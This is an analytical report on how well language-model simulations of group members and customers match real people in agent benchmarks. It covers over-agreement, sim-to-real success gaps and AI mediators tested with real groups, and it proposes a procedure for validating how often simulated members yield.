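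Only 34.6% of the simulated members in chat mode kept their assigned answer throughout the discussion, and only 17.1% did in reasoning mode. The members who changed their answers were not necessarily persuaded by others. When Shao hid the other members' messages in another experiment, consensus in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so those members were responding to one another. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, and every group that still reached consensus agreed on the correct answer. Many members in reasoning mode had apparently solved the puzzle again for themselves.

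The instruction to defend an answer helped a little, lowering consensus in chat mode from 98.7% to 81.7%, but that is still far above any human figure. Repeating the assigned answer at every turn brought no further improvement. Builders of benchmarks such as ProMediate and SoCRATES, which rely on a line in the prompt to make a party stubborn, should therefore check how long the stubbornness lasts.

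Unlike a card puzzle, a disagreement about a holiday has no right answer, because reasoning can't show that Jun ought to enjoy the City Wall. Shao also simulated five classroom groups, 20 students in all, who had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The simulated groups converged less than the students and were more stubborn in their opinions. DEBATE, which also used questions without a right answer, found too much convergence in a far larger sample. DEBATE deserves more weight, but neither study involved people giving up something they wanted, so the size and even the direction of the simulations' error remain uncertain for travel plans and contracts.

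ProMediate and SoCRATES are the most exposed to this error because their parties argue freely. A mediator's measured gain will be too small if the parties settle too readily by themselves, since that leaves the mediator less to do, and too large if they respond too readily to the mediator's suggestions. The filter in SoCRATES guards against the first problem in its original disputes, but nothing guards against the second.

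In GroupTravelBench, members cannot talk to one another and a flag largely determines who yields, so the models' tendency to agree matters less. But nobody has checked whether the share of members willing to yield, about 54%, matches the share among real travellers.

### Simulated customers are easier to serve

Researchers have more human data on tests with a single user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to replace the simulated customer in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The people and 31 simulators did the same 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models playing the customer than it did with people.

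The conversations show some of the reasons. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. It also changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, who were more likely to blame the agent. These counts are approximate because they rely on matching words and phrases.

Making a simulator more realistic can be hard. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic either.

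Simulated and real success rates can also be similar on average but differ widely on particular tasks. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, spread evenly from those in which the agent had always failed with a simulated customer to those in which it had always succeeded. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50% by design, and the rate with participants in the United States was close, at 45.2%. But on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of people, and on tasks in which it had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 30.8%.

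How the tasks were selected may explain part of that last result. Five attempts at a task with a true success rate of 30.8% would all fail about 16% of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks may have been labeled that way by chance.

The agent's success rate with real people also varied between groups. It succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. A benchmark whose simulator matched the average participant would still represent some users badly.

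The customers in both studies had fixed goals, so the results concern cooperation more than yielding. The results still matter for group benchmarks, because an agent has to learn what people want before it can ask them to give anything up. GroupTravelBench's simulated members answer truthfully and use exact names for places and dishes, which probably makes their wishes easier to learn than those of real friends.

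### Mediators in real groups

AI mediation has had more mixed results in experiments with people than in simulations. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies at Google DeepMind in which groups of three decided how to divide money between charities. The 879 participants' choices determined how $7,200 in real donations was spent. In each round, members proposed a split privately, talked for five minutes and then proposed a split again.

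The first study compared three models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, used Gemini 2.5 Flash in two roles and included rounds without a facilitator. In one role it summarised the discussion, and in the other it stepped in when it noticed a problem, such as a member staying quiet. The table shows how closely the members' proposals agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Second study | Before discussion | After discussion | Change |
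|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 88.7 | 95.9 | +7.1 |
| Summarising facilitator | 87.6 | 96.1 | +8.5 |
| Problem-spotting facilitator | 87.9 | 95.0 | +7.1 |

Neither facilitator improved agreement significantly, but groups without one ended only 4.1 points short of full agreement, so even a perfect facilitator could have added little. Participants also had a reason to settle, because groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the donations.

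This result shows that the gains in SoCRATES can't be assumed for ordinary groups, many of which would have agreed anyway. It doesn't show that those gains are false, since SoCRATES kept only disputes that had stalled. Parisi and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), as evidence that facilitation by a language model may not reliably improve a group's performance.

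The facilitators changed what the groups decided. The average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis. They suggest that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. A consensus score would not reflect this shift. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than without one.

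Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, compared GPT-4 with novice human mediators on recorded role-plays in which a buyer had ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey and received a generic one. The model and the novices read the disputes, chose when to step in and wrote a message. Of 106 observers, 71 preferred the model's intervention and 35 the human's. Observers also rated the model's interventions higher on average for making a settlement more likely (7.39 out of 10, compared with 6.33).

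These disputes had already ended, so the messages could not affect them. Hale and colleagues therefore ran 98 live disputes with novice human mediators. The parties settled 81% of the time when the mediator spoke and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, which was not a significant difference. The researchers then asked GPT-4o when it would have stepped in. Among mediators whose timing was closer to the model's, 11% of disputes ended in deadlock, compared with 29% among the rest, though the underlying trend was not significant (p = 0.08).

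This could mean that the model has good timing. It could also be that in a calm dispute neither the model nor the human has much reason to speak, so their timing matches and the parties settle anyway. No disputant in either study dealt with a model mediator. The results show that observers like what a model writes, which is weak evidence that people would yield to it, since ProMediate's quality ratings did not predict growing agreement.

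### How a second simulator could change the ranking

Even if simulated people are unrealistic, a benchmark might still put agents in the right order. One test of this is to replace the simulator and see whether the order holds. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBench*, did so for eight agents that help a simulated user with everyday tasks shown in first-person videos. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed:

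| Agent | Qwen3.5-397B as the user | GPT-5.6-luna as the user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.9 | 36.5 | +1.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 22.2 | 25.9 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.1 | 22.3 | +3.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 18.7 | 21.6 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 16.8 | 17.5 | +0.7 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 13.4 | 15.2 | +1.8 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Omni | 7.4 | 6.4 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

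The ranking stayed the same, but the agents did not all benefit equally. Two agents swap places when the one behind gains on the other by more than the gap between them. For example, if Qwen3.6-Plus had started two points ahead of Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the same changes would have left it one point behind.

The shifts can also be larger than in EgoBench. When Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. This shows that scores from different simulators aren't comparable, but it doesn't show that a ranking of agents would change, because they tested only one agent.

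EgoBench's result may not carry over to benchmarks about compromise, because its builders tell the simulated user to resist persuasion. GroupTravelBench's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much yielding affects scores. If each accepted compromise saves two points, it adds about 0.48 to group utility. On that assumption, the nine models would have ranked in the same order even if the members had refused every request, although Qwen3-30B and the instruct version of Qwen3-4B would have been almost tied.

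The May 2026 ranking therefore depends little on how readily members yield, mainly because the agents rarely asked them to. It could depend more on how much members reveal, since the leading agent learned far more of their preferences than the others did. If a different simulator answered questions less fully, an agent that asks vague questions would lose more than one that asks precise questions.

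### What a human check can miss

GroupTravelBench uses one model to play its members, and Cheng and colleagues report no human check of how those members behave. Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025) did such a check in *COMPASS*, for a travel-planning benchmark with a single simulated user. An outside annotation service rated 198 of the user's replies, drawn from 45 conversations, on a scale of 1 to 5. The replies averaged 3.9 for clarity and 3.7 for fit with the conversation. The annotators also found invented facts in 6.1% of replies, failures in how the user revealed information in 4.0%, and failures in checking the agent's proposals in 0.5%.

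A check like this finds confusing or careless simulators and would take little effort to repeat for GroupTravelBench, but it can't show whether a real traveller would have given the same answer. "All right, I'll come to the wall" is clear and fits the conversation, so it would earn high marks even if nine out of ten real people in Jun's position would have refused. Realistic yielding depends on how often people say yes, which annotators can't judge from one reply at a time.

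### A procedure for validating yielding

The missing evidence is a set of human answers to the requests that agents make. A benchmark's builders could collect it and use it in four steps:

1. **Measure how often people refuse.** The builders put the same kinds of request to real group members and record whether each person agrees, refuses or doesn't answer. They keep separate figures for firm and mild preferences, and for requests with and without a good reason. With 100 independent requests of one kind, the measured rate should be within about ten percentage points of the true one, and with 400, within about five.
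2. **Match the simulator to those rates.** The match has to hold for each kind of request, because an overall average can mislead. If people give up 80% of mild preferences and 20% of firm ones, a simulator that gives up half of each has the right average and the wrong behaviour.
3. **Vary the simulator.** The builders rerun the benchmark with, say, three different models playing the members and three levels of yielding, one matched to people, one lower and one higher. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and the builders report how many pairs keep the same leader in all nine versions.
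4. **Test a smaller set of tasks with people.** The set includes small and large groups, and easy and hard tasks. The builders then report whether the agents finish in the same order as in the simulation.

The last step follows the advice of Zhou and colleagues, who recommend broad comparisons with simulators and a smaller human test of whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. The human test is practical because sixty tasks from GroupTravelBench would need about 250 people per agent, or 750 for three agents, a small fraction of what the whole benchmark would take. The builders should also use different people in this step than in the first, to avoid testing the simulator on the data they used to adjust it.

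The hardest part is giving people a real reason to refuse. Someone who is only pretending to dislike the City Wall loses nothing by agreeing to an imaginary visit. Paying people a bonus for each preference they keep would help, but the size of the bonus would influence how often they yielded. A small real decision, such as where a group of friends will eat that evening, would avoid this problem, but the benchmark's builders would no longer know everyone's preferences exactly.

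### Comparing agents on a simplified simulator

Defenders of simulation can reply that a benchmark can compare agents without realistic people, because every agent faces the same members. If those members yield too easily, they do so for every agent. Zhou and colleagues themselves consider simulators valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. The argument is sound when an error affects all agents about equally, as it nearly did in EgoBench.

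It fails when agents differ in how much they rely on the unrealistic behaviour. In this invented example, agent A plans well and rarely asks anyone to yield, while agent B plans less well and asks often. Each accepted compromise again adds 0.48 to group utility:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Group utility from planning alone | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Requests to yield per task | 1 | 4 |
| Group utility if members accept 54% of requests | 8.26 | 8.54 |
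| Group utility if members accept 20% of requests | 8.10 | 7.88 |

Agent B wins when members accept more than about 35% of requests, and agent A wins when they accept fewer. Although both agents met the same members under the same rules, the winner depends on the acceptance rate the builders chose. Real people might also become irritated by the fourth request, which would hurt agent B further.

This problem will grow if agents learn to ask for more compromises. Training on the benchmark would reward an agent for learning which requests the simulated members accept, and its advantage over other agents could come largely from habits that work only on simulated people.
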